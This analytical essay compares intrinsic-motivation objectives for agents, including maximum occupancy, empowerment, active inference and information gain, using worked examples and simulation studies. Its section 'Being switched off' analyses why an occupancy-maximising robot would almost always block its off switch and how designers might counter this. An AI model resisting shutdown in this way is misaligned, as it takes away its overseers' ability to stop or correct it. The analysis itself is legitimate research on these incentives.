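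Under the exponential rule, every available action has a probability above zero, including fatal ones. The agent can make a fatal choice extremely rare, but if it keeps coming across fatal options, it will eventually take one.

### Choosing between three rooms

Suppose an agent with α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.9 stands in a hallway with three doors and can't come back after going through one. Room A has two actions and room B has four, and every action in these two rooms leaves the agent where it is. Room C has ten actions, all fatal, and death has a value of 0. The weight of each door is exp(0.9 × V), where V is the value of the room behind it.

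| Room | Actions | Value of the room (nats) | Weight of the door | Chance of entering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, both safe | ln 2 / 0.1 = 6.93 | 2^9 = 512 | 0.2% |
| B | 4, all safe | ln 4 / 0.1 = 13.86 | 4^9 = 262,144 | 99.8% |
| C | 10, all fatal | ln 10 = 2.30 | 10^0.9 = 7.9 | 0.003% |

Room C offers the most freedom for a single step, but the agent almost never enters it. To an onlooker, the agent would seem to be trying to reach room B. It gives up nearly all its freedom in the hallway to get there, and the little randomness it keeps in that choice gains it only 0.002 nats over always choosing B.

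The agent's caution depends on its foresight. If γ is 0.3, the weights of the three doors are about 1.3, 1.8 and 2.0, and the agent becomes most likely to choose the fatal room. This change happens when γ falls to about 0.4.

The result also depends on how the modeller counts actions. Suppose room A's two actions are a step to the left and a step to the right, and the modeller lists slow, medium and fast versions of each, although speed has no further effect. Room A now has six actions and a value of 17.9, so the agent will enter it about 97% of the time, even though the outcomes it can bring about there are the same as before. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues leave open how an agent finds out which actions are available to it. To apply the principle to real animals, we would also need an independent way to decide what counts as one action.

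### Entropy relative to a random default

Many methods in machine learning reward an agent for staying close to a default policy instead of for entropy itself. If the default is to choose uniformly among the available actions, the reward at each step is

H(A|s) − ln |A(s)|

where |A(s)| is the number of actions available in state s. This is never more than zero, and the agent gets zero by choosing uniformly. In the three rooms, a free choice between two actions earns ln 2 − ln 2 = 0, and so does a free choice among four or among ten. Being dead, with only one thing to do, also earns 0. All the rooms are therefore worth the same, and the agent enters the fatal one a third of the time. When Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tried this objective in a simulated grid world, the agent moved at random and died very quickly.

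Comparing an agent with a default can leave its best policy the same as under the maximum occupancy principle. This happens if the default is spread evenly over the same list of actions in every state, even after death, because the agent then loses the same constant everywhere. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues acknowledge this, but find it hard to justify a default that includes actions the agent can't take.

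An occupancy agent with β = 0 is rewarded for the entropy of its actions, which equals ln |A(s)| minus a penalty for choosing unevenly. The first term depends only on the number of actions available in the state, so by the formal test it is an extrinsic reward. If an agent has nine actions whenever it is alive and one when it is dead, this term gives it a reward of ln 9 for each step it survives. This matters when judging the experiments, because the main rival agent in them gets a reward of 1 for being alive.

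### The experiments

The first experiment takes place in a grid of four connected rooms, each with food in a far corner. At each step, the agent can stay still or move in any of eight directions not blocked by a wall. Each step uses one unit of energy, and the agent can store up to 100 units and dies when it runs out. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues gave the occupancy agent no reward for eating, but when each visit to the food supplied ten units, it built up a store of energy and then travelled through all four rooms. When it was close to starving, it went to the food with almost no randomness. An agent that moved purely at random starved early.

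A strict reward maximiser would have been easy to beat on variety, so Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues added randomness to the reward agent. It took a random action with probability ε and the best action otherwise. They set ε to the highest value at which the reward agent still lived as long as the occupancy agent, which was 0.45 in the four rooms. The reward agent still spent most of its time near one food source and, on average, didn't visit the whole grid.

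In another version, one room was noisy, meaning that any action the agent took there moved it to a random neighbouring square. Agents with a positive β gain from this unpredictability, and they spent more time in the noisy room as β increased. They could get stuck there, as some curious learning agents do in front of television static, but they spent less time in the room as γ increased, because a far-sighted agent avoids places from which it can't reliably reach food.

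The prey-and-predator experiment produced more elaborate behaviour. A simulated mouse has a home that a cat can't enter, but the only food is outside, in an arena with an obstacle in the middle. The cat usually moves towards the mouse. The occupancy mouse often lured the cat round the obstacle and then ate the unguarded food. It ran away from the cat when it had plenty of energy, and risked getting caught when it was about to starve. It circled the obstacle about equally often in both directions, whereas the reward mouse went clockwise in up to 90% of its circuits. At a typical setting, an ε of only 0.06 matched the two mice's lifespans. Since both mice circled the obstacle, wanting to stay alive seems enough to produce the trick, and seeking variety explains why the occupancy mouse did it in both directions.

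In the cartpole, a standard control problem, an agent has to balance a pole on a moving cart. In this version, the agent could push the cart left or right, gently or hard, or do nothing. It died if the cart hit the end of the track or the pole tilted by more than 36 degrees, instead of the usual 12. The occupancy agent kept swinging the pole from side to side, which Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call dancing, while the reward agent held it almost upright. The reward agent in the main comparison had no added randomness, but a version whose lifespan matched the occupancy agent's also showed little variety.

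The researchers also tested a more complicated body, a simulated four-legged robot that died if its torso touched the ground or rose too high. They couldn't compute state values exactly, so they trained neural networks with soft actor-critic, a standard method that maximises reward plus entropy, and set the reward to zero. The robot learned to keep its balance, walk, jump and spin. A reward-maximising robot with about the same lifespan stayed much closer to its starting point and often barely moved. This comparison is harder than the one in *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* with a robot rewarded for moving right.

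When the robot also needed food, the occupancy version went straight to it and then wandered off in random directions. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues report that it reached the food faster than the reward robots. They left out one of the five reward robots because it often failed to find the food, which probably made the reward robots look better than they were.

In another experiment, an agent had a pet that moved at random, and a lever that opened or closed a fence across the pet's space. With β = 0, the fence was open about half the time. With β = 1, it was open nearly all the time, although the agent would have had more choices of its own if it had gone to the lever and used it. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describe this as a basic form of altruism. That seems too generous, because the agent values the unpredictability of the pet's position, not what the pet wants. It would open the fence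 just as readily for a ball that rolled at random, and it would gain nothing from freeing a pet that always walked the same route.

### Is staying alive a fair rival?

A reward for being alive makes a fairer comparison than a reward for food or speed, because it doesn't specify what the agent should do while alive. Both agents also have a reason to survive. The occupancy agent moves randomly where this is safe and precisely where it isn't, whereas the reward agent has the same probability ε of making a random move everywhere. The reward agents took their own random moves into account when they planned. When nearly half its moves will be random, an agent has a good reason to stay near food, so matching the lifespans may itself have kept the reward agent there.

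Ties between moves are a bigger problem. Food never runs out in the four rooms, so without added randomness, an agent rewarded only for living is indifferent between all moves that leave it enough energy to reach its next meal. If it broke these ties at random, it would wander whenever it had enough energy, even though it placed no value on variety. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues instead broke the ties by giving the reward agent a bonus for food, 100,000 times smaller than the reward for living, which makes the agent prefer to stay near the food. Even with random tie-breaking, the reward agent would differ from the occupancy agent in one way, since it would have no reason to save energy for longer trips.

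The cartpole may have a similar problem. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues explain that the upright position is the safest because it is farthest from the limits. But the basic version has no randomness, so an agent with perfect control could swing the pole for ever and live just as long as one that kept it upright. My best guess is that the agent prefers the upright position because the calculation approximates the values on a grid, which blurs the line between safe and fatal states.

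*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) provides a better control. Its agents live in a five-by-five grid with food sources in opposite corners, and can only find out whether a source has food by going there. Until then, they plan with a belief, the probability that each source is full. The paper compares the occupancy agent with an active inference agent, which tries to reach preferred states and get informative observations. Here its only preference was to avoid running out of energy. Both agents chose actions with the same kind of exponential rule, and the active inference agent's randomness was adjustable. At a setting where the two had similar action entropy and similar lifespans, the occupancy agent travelled between the food sources 13.3 times per thousand steps and the active inference agent 3.8 times. The amount of randomness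 can't explain this difference. But the active inference agent isn't motivated only by survival either. It also seeks information, which it can get only at the food sources, so it has another reason to stay near one.

The experiments support the claim that behaviour can look purposeful without a reward for the purpose. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues acknowledge that when β = 0, their objective is the same as that of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning with the reward set to zero. But changing an agent's body can have much the same effect as changing its reward. An experimenter can make a maximum-entropy agent eat more often by giving its food reward more weight relative to entropy, and can make an occupancy agent eat more often by giving it a smaller energy store.

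### What death has to be like

These results depend on giving death a value of zero. Kiefer objects that real death is not a low-entropy state, because the body breaks down and mixes with its surroundings. An agent that simply maximised entropy should find death attractive, unless its model already separates the agent from its environment.

This could easily happen in the three-room example. Suppose that β is 1 and that, after the agent dies in room C, its remains move at random among five equally likely states at every step. Death is then worth ln 5 / 0.1, or 16.1 nats, which is more than the 13.9 nats of a free life in room B, so the agent would usually enter room C.

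The objection doesn't apply if β is 0, since a dead animal makes no choices, whatever its molecules do. But setting β to 0 leaves out half of what counts as occupancy in the theorem. It also requires the modeller to decide which events are the agent's actions and which merely happen to it. Kiefer seems right to conclude that the survival instinct is partly built into this division.

### Variety without further learning

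Occupancy agents never settle into a routine, but they stop learning once they find the solution. Because the solution is unique, they then use the same action probabilities in a given state for ever. In room B, for example, such an agent will always choose each of the four actions with probability 1/4.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues predict lasting randomness in animals' behaviour. Their examples include mice that still make some random choices in simple tasks after long training, and adult male songbirds, whose songs vary more when they sing alone than when they are courting. The mice's randomness may just come from noisy brains. The birds are better evidence, because they seem able to reduce the variation when it matters. But it isn't obvious why an occupancy agent would reduce it for courtship, since mating does little for the singer's own future paths. A bird that wanted a mate and practised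 while alone would show the same pattern.

A more specific prediction is that animals should behave more randomly when they are well fed and safe. The occupancy agent that Mylonas and Moreno-Bote simulated varied its actions much more once its energy rose above about half of the maximum. Finding the same pattern in animals would count against explaining their variability as constant noise. It wouldn't establish the maximum occupancy principle, because the active inference agent also became more random as its energy rose.

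The agent does learn on the way to the solution. The four-legged robot trained for about three million steps and discovered ways of moving that nobody had asked for. But its objective rewards a skill only for the future choices that the skill makes possible. Once training has found the best policy, more practice can't improve it. If an agent also has to learn how its world works, its policy will change as its model improves, but in a finite world with fixed laws these changes will shrink as there is less left to learn.

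Adding beliefs doesn't remove this limit. The agent in the five-by-five grid updates its belief about a food source whenever it visits, and it acts differently when it thinks the source is full. But the rule that connects its beliefs to its actions never changes, so it is no better at travelling between the two sources after a thousand trips than it was at the start.

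## Empowerment, active inference and information gain compared

The occupancy objective counts an agent's choices regardless of their outcomes. Empowerment, active inference and information gain also need no task-specific reward, but they assign value to control over the future, preferred and predictable outcomes, and knowledge, respectively. *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* treats these theories as variations on path entropy, but they lead to different actions even in very simple situations.

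Most of them rely on mutual information, which measures how much we learn about Y by finding out X:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

H(Y|X) is the average entropy that Y still has once we know X. Suppose a mouse turns towards one of two dishes at random, with equal probability. If it always reaches the dish it turns towards, the mutual information between its turn and the dish it reaches is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. If a moving wall sends it to a random dish whichever way it turns, the mutual information is zero, although the mouse's choice is just as random.

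### Empowerment

Empowerment is the largest mutual information that an agent could create between its next n actions and the state it ends up in:

E(s) = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Sₙ)

The maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions. In a world without randomness, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in exactly n steps. To compute it, the agent lists every sequence of n actions, works out where each leads, and adjusts the probabilities of the sequences until the mutual information stops rising. The agent then moves to the neighbouring state with the highest empowerment.

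Empowerment solves one problem with the occupancy principle. If the modeller lists slow, medium and fast versions of the same two steps, the largest possible action entropy rises from ln 2 to ln 6. Empowerment stays at ln 2, because the extra versions don't lead anywhere new.

The resulting behaviour is rather dull. When Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues put an empowerment agent with a five-step horizon in their four-room grid, it preferred the middle of a room, from which it could reach the most places. It repeatedly went to the food when its energy was low and then returned to the middle. In the cartpole task, the agent kept the pole close to upright, since small pushes there lead to very different positions. Its only randomness came from errors in estimating empowerment.

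An agent that keeps its options open and never uses them is the case that defeats empowerment. Tiomkin and Tishby (2017), in *A Unified Bellman Equation for Causal Information and Value*, give probably the best defence, which is that such an agent is ready for any target. To decide where to put a firehouse, they computed a quantity related to empowerment for every block of a simulated city. The values were highest roughly where the average distance to all other blocks was shortest, and in a city without walls both measures picked the same block. This is a good argument for a fire engine, which has to wait for calls, but it doesn't explain why a well-fed mouse would explore a maze.

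### Active inference

Active inference is a theory of perception and action associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston. The agent has a model of how hidden states of the world, s, produce its observations, o. It also has a distribution P(o) that gives high probability to the observations it prefers, such as a normal body temperature. It scores each action by its expected free energy, and lower scores are better:

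G(a) = D[Q(o|a) ‖ P(o)] + E[H(o|s)]

Q(o|a) is what the agent expects to observe after action a. The first term, called risk, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the expected observations match the preferred ones and grows as they differ. The second term, called ambiguity, is the average uncertainty about the observation that would remain if the agent knew the state. We can rearrange the two terms into

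G(a) = −E[ln P(o)] − I(s; o|a)

The agent therefore looks for observations that it prefers and observations that tell it something about the hidden state.

When an agent can observe the full state of its world, minimising expected free energy comes close to maximising ordinary reward. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that the best policy is then deterministic. They also prove that, in a deterministic world with an infinite discounted horizon, the agent behaves as if it received a reward of 1 for being alive and 0 for being dead. In their simulations, the agent visited only part of the grid.

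The standard objection to active inference is the dark-room problem. An agent that wants its observations to match its expectations should find a dark, quiet room and stay there. One reply is that living things don't expect darkness and starvation. Kiefer describes the preferred observations as those a creature has to keep making to persist, so a hungry animal would leave the room. But the room that Moreno-Bote and colleagues describe already contains food, water and shelter, so hunger wouldn't drive an animal out of it.

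Defenders can also appeal to the information term. If the agent likes all observations equally, the first term of the rearranged formula is the same everywhere, and only information matters. A dark room provides none, so the agent leaves. But if the agent assigns ten times as much probability to what it observes in the room as to what it observes outside, it will leave only if it expects to learn more than ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, per step. If the world outside never changes, the agent will eventually have too little left to learn there to meet this threshold.

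### Information gain

Information-gain agents have no preferred observations. Let Θ stand for the unknown facts about how the world works. The reward for an action is the amount by which the agent expects the next state S′ to reduce its uncertainty about Θ:

I(Θ; S′) = H(Θ) − H(Θ|S′)

Every term also depends on the action and on everything the agent has seen so far. *Adapting Behaviour via Intrinsic Reward* (2019) shows that, for an agent that updates its beliefs exactly by Bayes' rule, this equals the average distance its beliefs will move. The agent has to predict the possible results of each action, work out how much each result would change its beliefs, and average those changes.

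The usual counterexample is a television that shows random static. An agent that seeks surprise will watch it forever, because it can never predict the next picture. The reply is that information gain counts only uncertainty that more data can remove, and so excludes randomness, which no amount of data can remove. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains this distinction.

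Suppose the television shows the flips of a fair coin, and the viewer starts out thinking that every possible bias of the coin is equally likely. The first flip gives 0.19 nats of information about the bias. After 100 flips, the next one gives only about 0.005 nats, though it is as surprising as the first, at 0.69 nats. A viewer seeking information therefore soon turns to something else.

This reply works for a simple television, but if the television can show millions of different pictures, a viewer that has to learn the probability of each one may die before losing interest. Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, prove a similar result for an active inference agent that has to learn which observations each state produces. The agent can prefer a worse action because that action yields many distinct observations. Its losses then grow in proportion to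 the number of episodes, as long as the world has more than about twice as many states as there are episodes.

Information gain can also fall too fast. Kandemir and Çelikok show that after N tries of an action, the information from one more try shrinks like 1/N, while the error in the action's estimated value shrinks only like 1/√N. Over 10,000 tries, the information falls by a factor of about 10,000 and the error by a factor of only about 100. An agent that gets unlucky early on with the best action may therefore stop trying it before learning how good it is. Taking the square root of the information gain fixes this, but the agent then has no better guarantee than one that simply counts how often it has tried each action.

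The repaired agent has an advantage when the goals depend on what it has already seen. Kandemir and Çelikok compare it with a standard method that explores only where uncertainty affects the value of the current goal. If an adversary chooses each new goal after looking at the agent's data, the standard method's losses can grow nearly in proportion to the number of episodes, K, while the repaired agent's grow roughly in proportion to √K. The √K guarantee also covers agents that set their own goals from experience. This gives an open-ended agent a good reason to value information, although information gain alone would leave it with nothing to pursue once it fully understood a fixed, finite world.

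### Causal entropic forces

Alex Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer proposed causal entropic forces in 2013. They describe a physical system that moves as if a force were pushing it towards states with more possible futures:

F(x) = T ∇S(x, τ)

S(x, τ) is the entropy of what could happen within a fixed time τ after starting at x, ∇S is the direction in which that entropy rises fastest, and T sets the strength of the force. A particle in a box moves to the middle because near a wall some of its possible paths would be cut off. Wissner-Gross and Freer measure the entropy of whole paths, but Moreno-Bote and colleagues treat the theory as a special case of their own in which only the entropy of the final state counts.

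This objective fails because its horizon, τ, is fixed. If a large hall lies at the end of a corridor that takes six seconds to cross, and τ is five seconds, the hall has no effect on the force. Defenders can choose a longer τ, but then they have to explain why they chose that value. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues add that such agents, like empowerment agents, tend to stay close to the best state once they reach it.

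### Four small choices and the endless roulette

The table shows the value of a single step under each objective, in nats. The active inference column shows how much the step lowers expected free energy for an agent that sees every state clearly and has no preference among outcomes.

| What the agent can do | Occupancy (β = 0) | Empowerment | Active inference | Information gain | Causal entropic forces |
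|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose among 4 actions that lead to 4 different places | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0 | 0 | 1.39 |
| Choose among 4 actions that all lead to the same place | 1.39 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Take the only action, which leads to any of 4 places at random | 0 | 0 | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 |
| Take the only action, which always leads to the same one of 4 places, but the agent doesn't know which | 0 | 0 | 1.39 the first time, then 0 | 1.39 the first time, then 0 | 0 |

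The third row shows that active inference also has a problem with noisy televisions. If the agent's model represents each random picture as a new state of the world, seeing the picture counts as gaining information about that state. If the model represents the randomness as noise in the agent's vision, the ambiguity term cancels this gain.

Only the occupancy agent gains anything in the second row, and the endless roulette is an extreme version of that row. If a wheel offers a million bets, a gambler who maximises occupancy gains ln 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats, from each spin, whether or not the bets affect anything. Walking with nine possible moves yields only 2.2 nats per step. An empowerment agent would ignore bets that have no effect, and an information-gain agent would leave after learning the odds.

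The main reply is that a gambler who plans far ahead will stop to get food. In the noisy-room experiment, occupancy agents that looked further ahead spent less time where they couldn't reliably get food. But the need to eat only interrupts the gambling. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also mention evidence that people do like noisy televisions under some conditions, so a theory of behaviour perhaps shouldn't rule such cases out. A defender could add that nobody can tell a million bets apart, and that a gambler who can distinguish only ten kinds of bet gains 2.3 nats per spin, about as much as by walking around.

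### Does entropy have a special claim?

Moreno-Bote and colleagues ask whether entropy or mutual information is more fundamental. They favour entropy because it is additive over time, which makes its Bellman equation possible. The mutual information between a path of actions and a path of states generally isn't additive.

For example, suppose a light in a mouse's box switches on or off at random every second. The mouse turns left when the light is on and right when it is off, and its turns have no effect on the light. Each turn therefore shares no information with the light that comes next, and the sum over single steps is zero. But over two steps, the second turn depends on the light that followed the first. The path of turns and the path of light states therefore share ln 2, or 0.69 nats, which neither single-step term includes.

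The extra information comes from the light's influence on the mouse. Directed information leaves it out, because it counts only the influence of actions on later states. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) explains that this measure suits systems with feedback, and that it equals mutual information only when influence runs one way. In the example, the directed information from the turns to the light is zero for each step and zero in total. Tiomkin and Tishby prove that it always adds up in a Markov decision process:

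D(s) = I(A; S′|s) + E[D(S′)]

D(s) is the directed information from all the agent's future actions to all its future states. It satisfies a Bellman equation like the one for path entropy. The equation has no discount factor, so D may grow without limit over an endless future, but adding one is easy.

Tiomkin and Tishby's measure differs slightly from the original empowerment. If an agent can flip a light switch at every step, its directed information grows by ln 2 per step, while its empowerment stays at ln 2 over any horizon, because the switch always ends up either on or off. An agent can still plan with the original version by treating each state's empowerment as a reward and adding up those rewards.

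Moreno-Bote and colleagues also call information gain intractable because it isn't additive. That seems to be a mistake, since what an agent learns about the world from a sequence of observations equals the sum of what it learns at each step, given everything it saw before. *VIME* (2016), a machine-learning exploration method, relies on this when it adds up information gains along a trajectory as rewards. Information gain is still hard to compute, because the agent's state has to include everything it has learned.

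Additivity is convenient, but it alone does not make entropy more fundamental than extrinsic reward. It singles out entropy only among measures that depend solely on a path's probability. Extrinsic rewards, such as the number of dishes a robot washes, can also add up over time.

### A test with two uncertain food sources

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote compared three of these objectives in September 2026, in the five-by-five grid with food in two opposite corners. Each agent can stay still or move one square up, down, left or right. It uses one unit of energy per step, can store up to 30, and gains 15 when it steps onto a full food source. In the basic version, a full source stays full with probability 0.8 at each step, and an empty one refills with probability 0.2.

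The active inference agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(−d × G), where d is a setting called precision, so a higher precision makes its choices less random. It matched the occupancy agent most closely at d = 0.8, where the two switched between food sources 13.3 and 3.8 times per thousand steps. The occupancy agent also spent less time standing on a source (26% against 41%) and more time two or more steps from the nearest one (42% against 22%).

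No other precision closed this gap. Raising d from 0.5 to 10 lengthened the active inference agent's average life from 539 steps to 4,883, but the entropy of the squares it visited fell from 2.7 to 0.7 nats, out of a maximum of 3.2 for 25 squares. An entropy of 2.7 nats is equivalent to spreading time evenly over about 15 squares, and 0.7 to two. At d = 10, the agent stood on a single food source 99.8% of the time.

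The empowerment agent also stayed near one source, but this is weak evidence about empowerment. The agent looked only five steps ahead, and the sources are eight steps apart, so it could never take the other one into account. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote didn't try a horizon of ten steps because of the computation required. With five actions, the number of sequences to check for each state rises from 3,125 to nearly ten million.

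The active inference result depends on the preferences the researchers chose. They made every combination of position and energy equally desirable, except for having no energy, which they gave a probability of one in a million. These preferences don't reward an agent for spreading out over the grid, because risk compares them with the agent's prediction for the next step, not with where it has been. Since the agent can predict its own moves perfectly, all squares without food carry the same risk as long as it stays alive.

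The food sources are more attractive for two reasons. Observations there are reliable, which lowers ambiguity by 0.69 nats per step. The agent also can't be sure that the food is still there, so its next energy level is uncertain. With these preferences, that uncertainty lowers the risk, by about 0.5 nats for an agent that has just checked the source. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote acknowledge that an active inference agent would explore more widely if more places were uncertain.

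The active inference agent also explored more because the researchers set its penalty for permanent death at 100 nats, instead of the 1,382 nats implied by its own preferences. With the higher penalty, the agent lived far longer and used a much smaller part of the grid, so the contrast with the occupancy agent would probably have been greater. With no penalty, at low and moderate precision, it preferred being nearly starved to being full.

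Moreno-Bote also co-developed the occupancy principle, and the study measures success partly by how widely an agent roams, which is close to what his theory predicts. Active inference at high precision would do better if success were measured by how long the agent survives. The comparison would be more convincing if researchers who favour active inference chose the preferences and repeated the test in a world where food isn't the only uncertain thing.

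### One theory or several?

Kiefer argues that these theories are all forms of constrained entropy maximisation. Empowerment maximises the entropy of actions, subject to the constraint that the results reveal which actions the agent took. Active inference maximises the entropy of expected states, subject to the constraint that the states and observations are likely under the agent's model, which includes its preferences. The occupancy principle states no explicit constraint, but it divides actions from states in a way that makes death a state without choices. In Kiefer's view, it differs from active inference mainly in leaving implicit the constraint that keeps the agent alive.

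Kiefer also answers the proof that active inference agents are deterministic. A broader version of the theory, called generalised free energy, treats the agent's policy as one more thing to infer. It minimises

F = E[G] − H(policy)

Active inference gives each policy a probability proportional to exp(−G), where G is the policy's expected free energy. Occupancy agents use the same kind of exponential rule. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues, 2018) separates the theory's method of inference from its objective, and shows that empowerment and other intrinsic motivations can replace expected free energy.

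The unification is correct but not very informative, because so many theories fit it. An agent that maximises the number of clean dishes plus the entropy of its actions is also a constrained entropy maximiser. An agent's behaviour depends on which entropy it maximises and under which constraint, and the table shows that agents that differ in these respects can make opposite choices.

Kiefer's summary leaves out another difference, at least for the agents in the 2026 test. Both choose actions at random by an exponential rule, but only the occupancy agent values the choices it will have later. It adds the entropy of its choice in a future state to that state's value, so a state with four equally good actions is worth 1.39 nats more than a state with just one of them. The active inference agent only averages the free energies of the four actions, so it values the two states equally. If it also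 counted the entropy of its future choices, it might switch between the food sources more often. Rerunning the test with only that change would show how much of the gap comes from the preferences.

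## How the body shapes and limits behaviour

The agents in the five-by-five grid had minimal bodies, each with five moves, an energy counter and one way to die. Moreno-Bote and colleagues think the body is perhaps the major limit on behaviour in real animals. Rodents and primates, for instance, can pick up small objects easily by pressing a thumb against their fingers, while birds lack this grip and are less dexterous. A Markov decision process can represent a body through the actions available in each state, the rule that turns actions into movement, the energy store and the terminal states.

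### What each part of a body rules out

Suppose a robot can choose from four actions at each step. Over ten steps it has 4^10, or about a million, possible action sequences. If three of those steps lead through a corridor with only one way to go, it has only 4^7, or 16,384. An agent that maximises path entropy will therefore avoid the corridor unless enough paths open up at the other end.

The rule that turns actions into movement can rule out a behaviour without removing any action. For example, the simulated four-legged robot that learned to walk, jump and spin can jump by bending several legs and quickly straightening them, but it can't fly. It can move its legs as freely in mid-air as on the ground, but it has nothing to push against. If it takes off at 3 metres per second, its centre of mass will rise about 46 centimetres and return to its starting height after about 0.6 seconds, whatever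 its legs do. An occupancy agent with β = 0 still gets full credit for kicking in the air, whereas an empowerment agent gets credit only for the different postures it can reach.

Energy has to be part of the state, because what an agent can do next depends on how much it has left. If e is the energy now and E is the most the body can store, the energy after one step is

e′ = min(E, e − c(a) + f(s′))

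where c(a) is the cost of the action and f(s′) is the food in the next state. Suppose an animal on a large open grid can move one square at a time in four directions, each step costs one unit, and food is available on only one square. If it sets out with a full store of 20 units, it can go at most ten steps from the food and get back alive, since it eats on the step that brings it back. That puts 221 squares within reach. If it can store 40 units, it can go 20 steps and reach 841 squares. Doubling the store roughly quadruples the territory, although the animal's legs and its list of moves are the same as before.

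An agent that reaches a terminal state loses every path that would have continued beyond it. Moreno-Bote and colleagues count dehydration, very low blood sugar, badly broken bones and concussion as terminal states. They suggest that thirst, muscle pain and fatigue evolved as warnings that a terminal state is near. Without such warnings, an animal that maximised the entropy of its actions would jerk its limbs about at high speed and wear out its joints.

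Pain makes it harder to treat the body as only a boundary. An animal that avoids pain is responding to a signal about its state, which is an extrinsic reward by the formal test. Moreno-Bote and colleagues can answer that pain works like a drive and serves the objective. In that case, pain should be roughly proportional to the future paths at risk. This often seems false, since a wasp sting hurts a lot but leaves most people with almost all their future options.

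### Excluding death or punishing it

Moreno-Bote and colleagues think a designer could not reproduce an occupancy agent's behaviour by attaching an infinite penalty to death. They expect such a penalty to produce a deterministic agent that stays very far from danger, whereas an occupancy agent excludes fatal moves and varies its behaviour among the safe ones. In a world without randomness, they are wrong about the effect of the penalty.

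A robot stands on a ledge of five squares in a row, with a drop at each end. At each step it can move left, move right or stay. Falling off earns minus infinity and everything else earns zero, so any policy that might step off scores minus infinity and all others score zero. The penalty therefore forbids only two moves, one at each end of the ledge, and leaves the rest tied. Standing in the middle for ever, standing at the edge for ever and wandering at random over all five squares are all optimal.

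The designer can also add the entropy of the robot's actions to its reward, with a discount factor of 0.9. Under the exponential rule, a fatal move has a weight of exp(−∞), which is zero, so an infinite penalty has the same effect as deleting the move from the list. The robot then spends about 32% of its time on the middle square, 25% on each of the squares next to it and 9% on each end square. If it chose evenly among its safe moves, it would spend 15% of its time on each end square. The entropy term therefore produces both the variety and a mild preference for the middle, where the robot has more moves to choose from. The contrast that Moreno-Bote and colleagues describe comes from this term and doesn't depend on whether the designer excludes death or punishes it infinitely.

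The published version of the occupancy principle, which gives death a value of zero, makes fatal moves rare but doesn't exclude them. On this ledge, a robot on an end square would step off about once in 14,000 choices, and it would fall after roughly 80,000 steps on average. To rule out falls, the modeller has to delete the fatal moves or add the infinite penalty.

"Maximal avoidance" better describes an agent with a large but finite penalty in a noisy world. Suppose gusts of wind can carry the robot any distance, though longer distances are less likely. A robot with a large finite penalty and no entropy term will keep returning to the middle, where it is least likely to fall. An infinite penalty cannot guide the robot, because every policy carries some risk of death and so scores minus infinity.

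### Being switched off

Moreno-Bote and colleagues give an empty battery as one example of a terminal state, since a robot without power can only stay still. Being switched off is formally the same, so the occupancy principle gives a robot a reason to prevent it.

If a robot normally has four safe actions at every step and a discount factor of 0.9, its future is worth 13.9 nats. When someone is about to switch it off for good and one of its four actions blocks the switch, that action has a weight of 4^9, or 262,144, and each of the others has a weight of 1. The robot will therefore let the person switch it off about once in 87,000 such cases. Even if it expects to be off for only ten steps, it will allow this only about once in 1,100 cases.

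The designer could instead give the "off" state its own value. If this value is also 13.9 nats, the robot is indifferent and blocks the switch a quarter of the time, by chance. If the value is much higher, the robot will try to get itself switched off. Deleting the action that blocks the switch is simpler, but it works only if the designer can think of every way the robot could block the switch.

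A reward maximiser can also have a reason to avoid being switched off. A robot rewarded for each clean dish loses reward if it is switched off while dirty dishes remain. But it may run out of dishes, whereas an occupancy agent always has more paths to lose. Neither agent will protect a switch that its world model doesn't include. The simulated agents described so far had no off switch, so this behaviour is a prediction from the equations, not an experimental result.

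In *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) expect that an artificial general intelligence able to choose its own goals would not share human interests and might be impossible for humans to control. The robot in this example cannot choose its own goals, but the objective its designer chose is enough on its own to make it resist.

### Whole-body models of flies and rats

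*Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion* (Vaxenburg, Siwanowicz and colleagues, 2025) describes a much more detailed body than models that use ledges and grids. The researchers imaged a female fruit fly under a microscope, divided its body into 67 parts and linked these at 66 joints, which together allow 102 independent movements. They set the joint limits from poses in videos of real flies. The simulated feet can stick to surfaces, as a real fly's feet do when it walks on a ceiling. A simplified model of the air calculates the lift and drag that the wing movements produce.

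They then trained neural networks to control this body by rewarding them for matching about an hour of filmed walking and less than a minute of filmed flight. The flight network started from a fixed wing beat and learned to adjust it so that the body followed the path of a real fly. Like real flies, the simulated fly made its sharpest manoeuvres with only small changes to the wing beat. A model without wings or air could predict that a fly turns, but not how little the wing beat has to change.

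Other predictions concern quantities that exist only if there is a body. Wang-Chen and Ramdya (2026), in *The embodied brain*, explain that researchers can replay an animal's recorded movements in a body model, work out the joint angles, and calculate the forces that would produce them. This lets them estimate internal forces, muscle activity, sensory feedback and energy use, which are hard to measure in a moving animal. The quality of the estimates depends on how accurate the model is, and most models simplify the muscles and treat body parts as rigid. Vaxenburg and colleagues advise against reading biological meaning into their network's control signals and recommend interpreting only the resulting torques.

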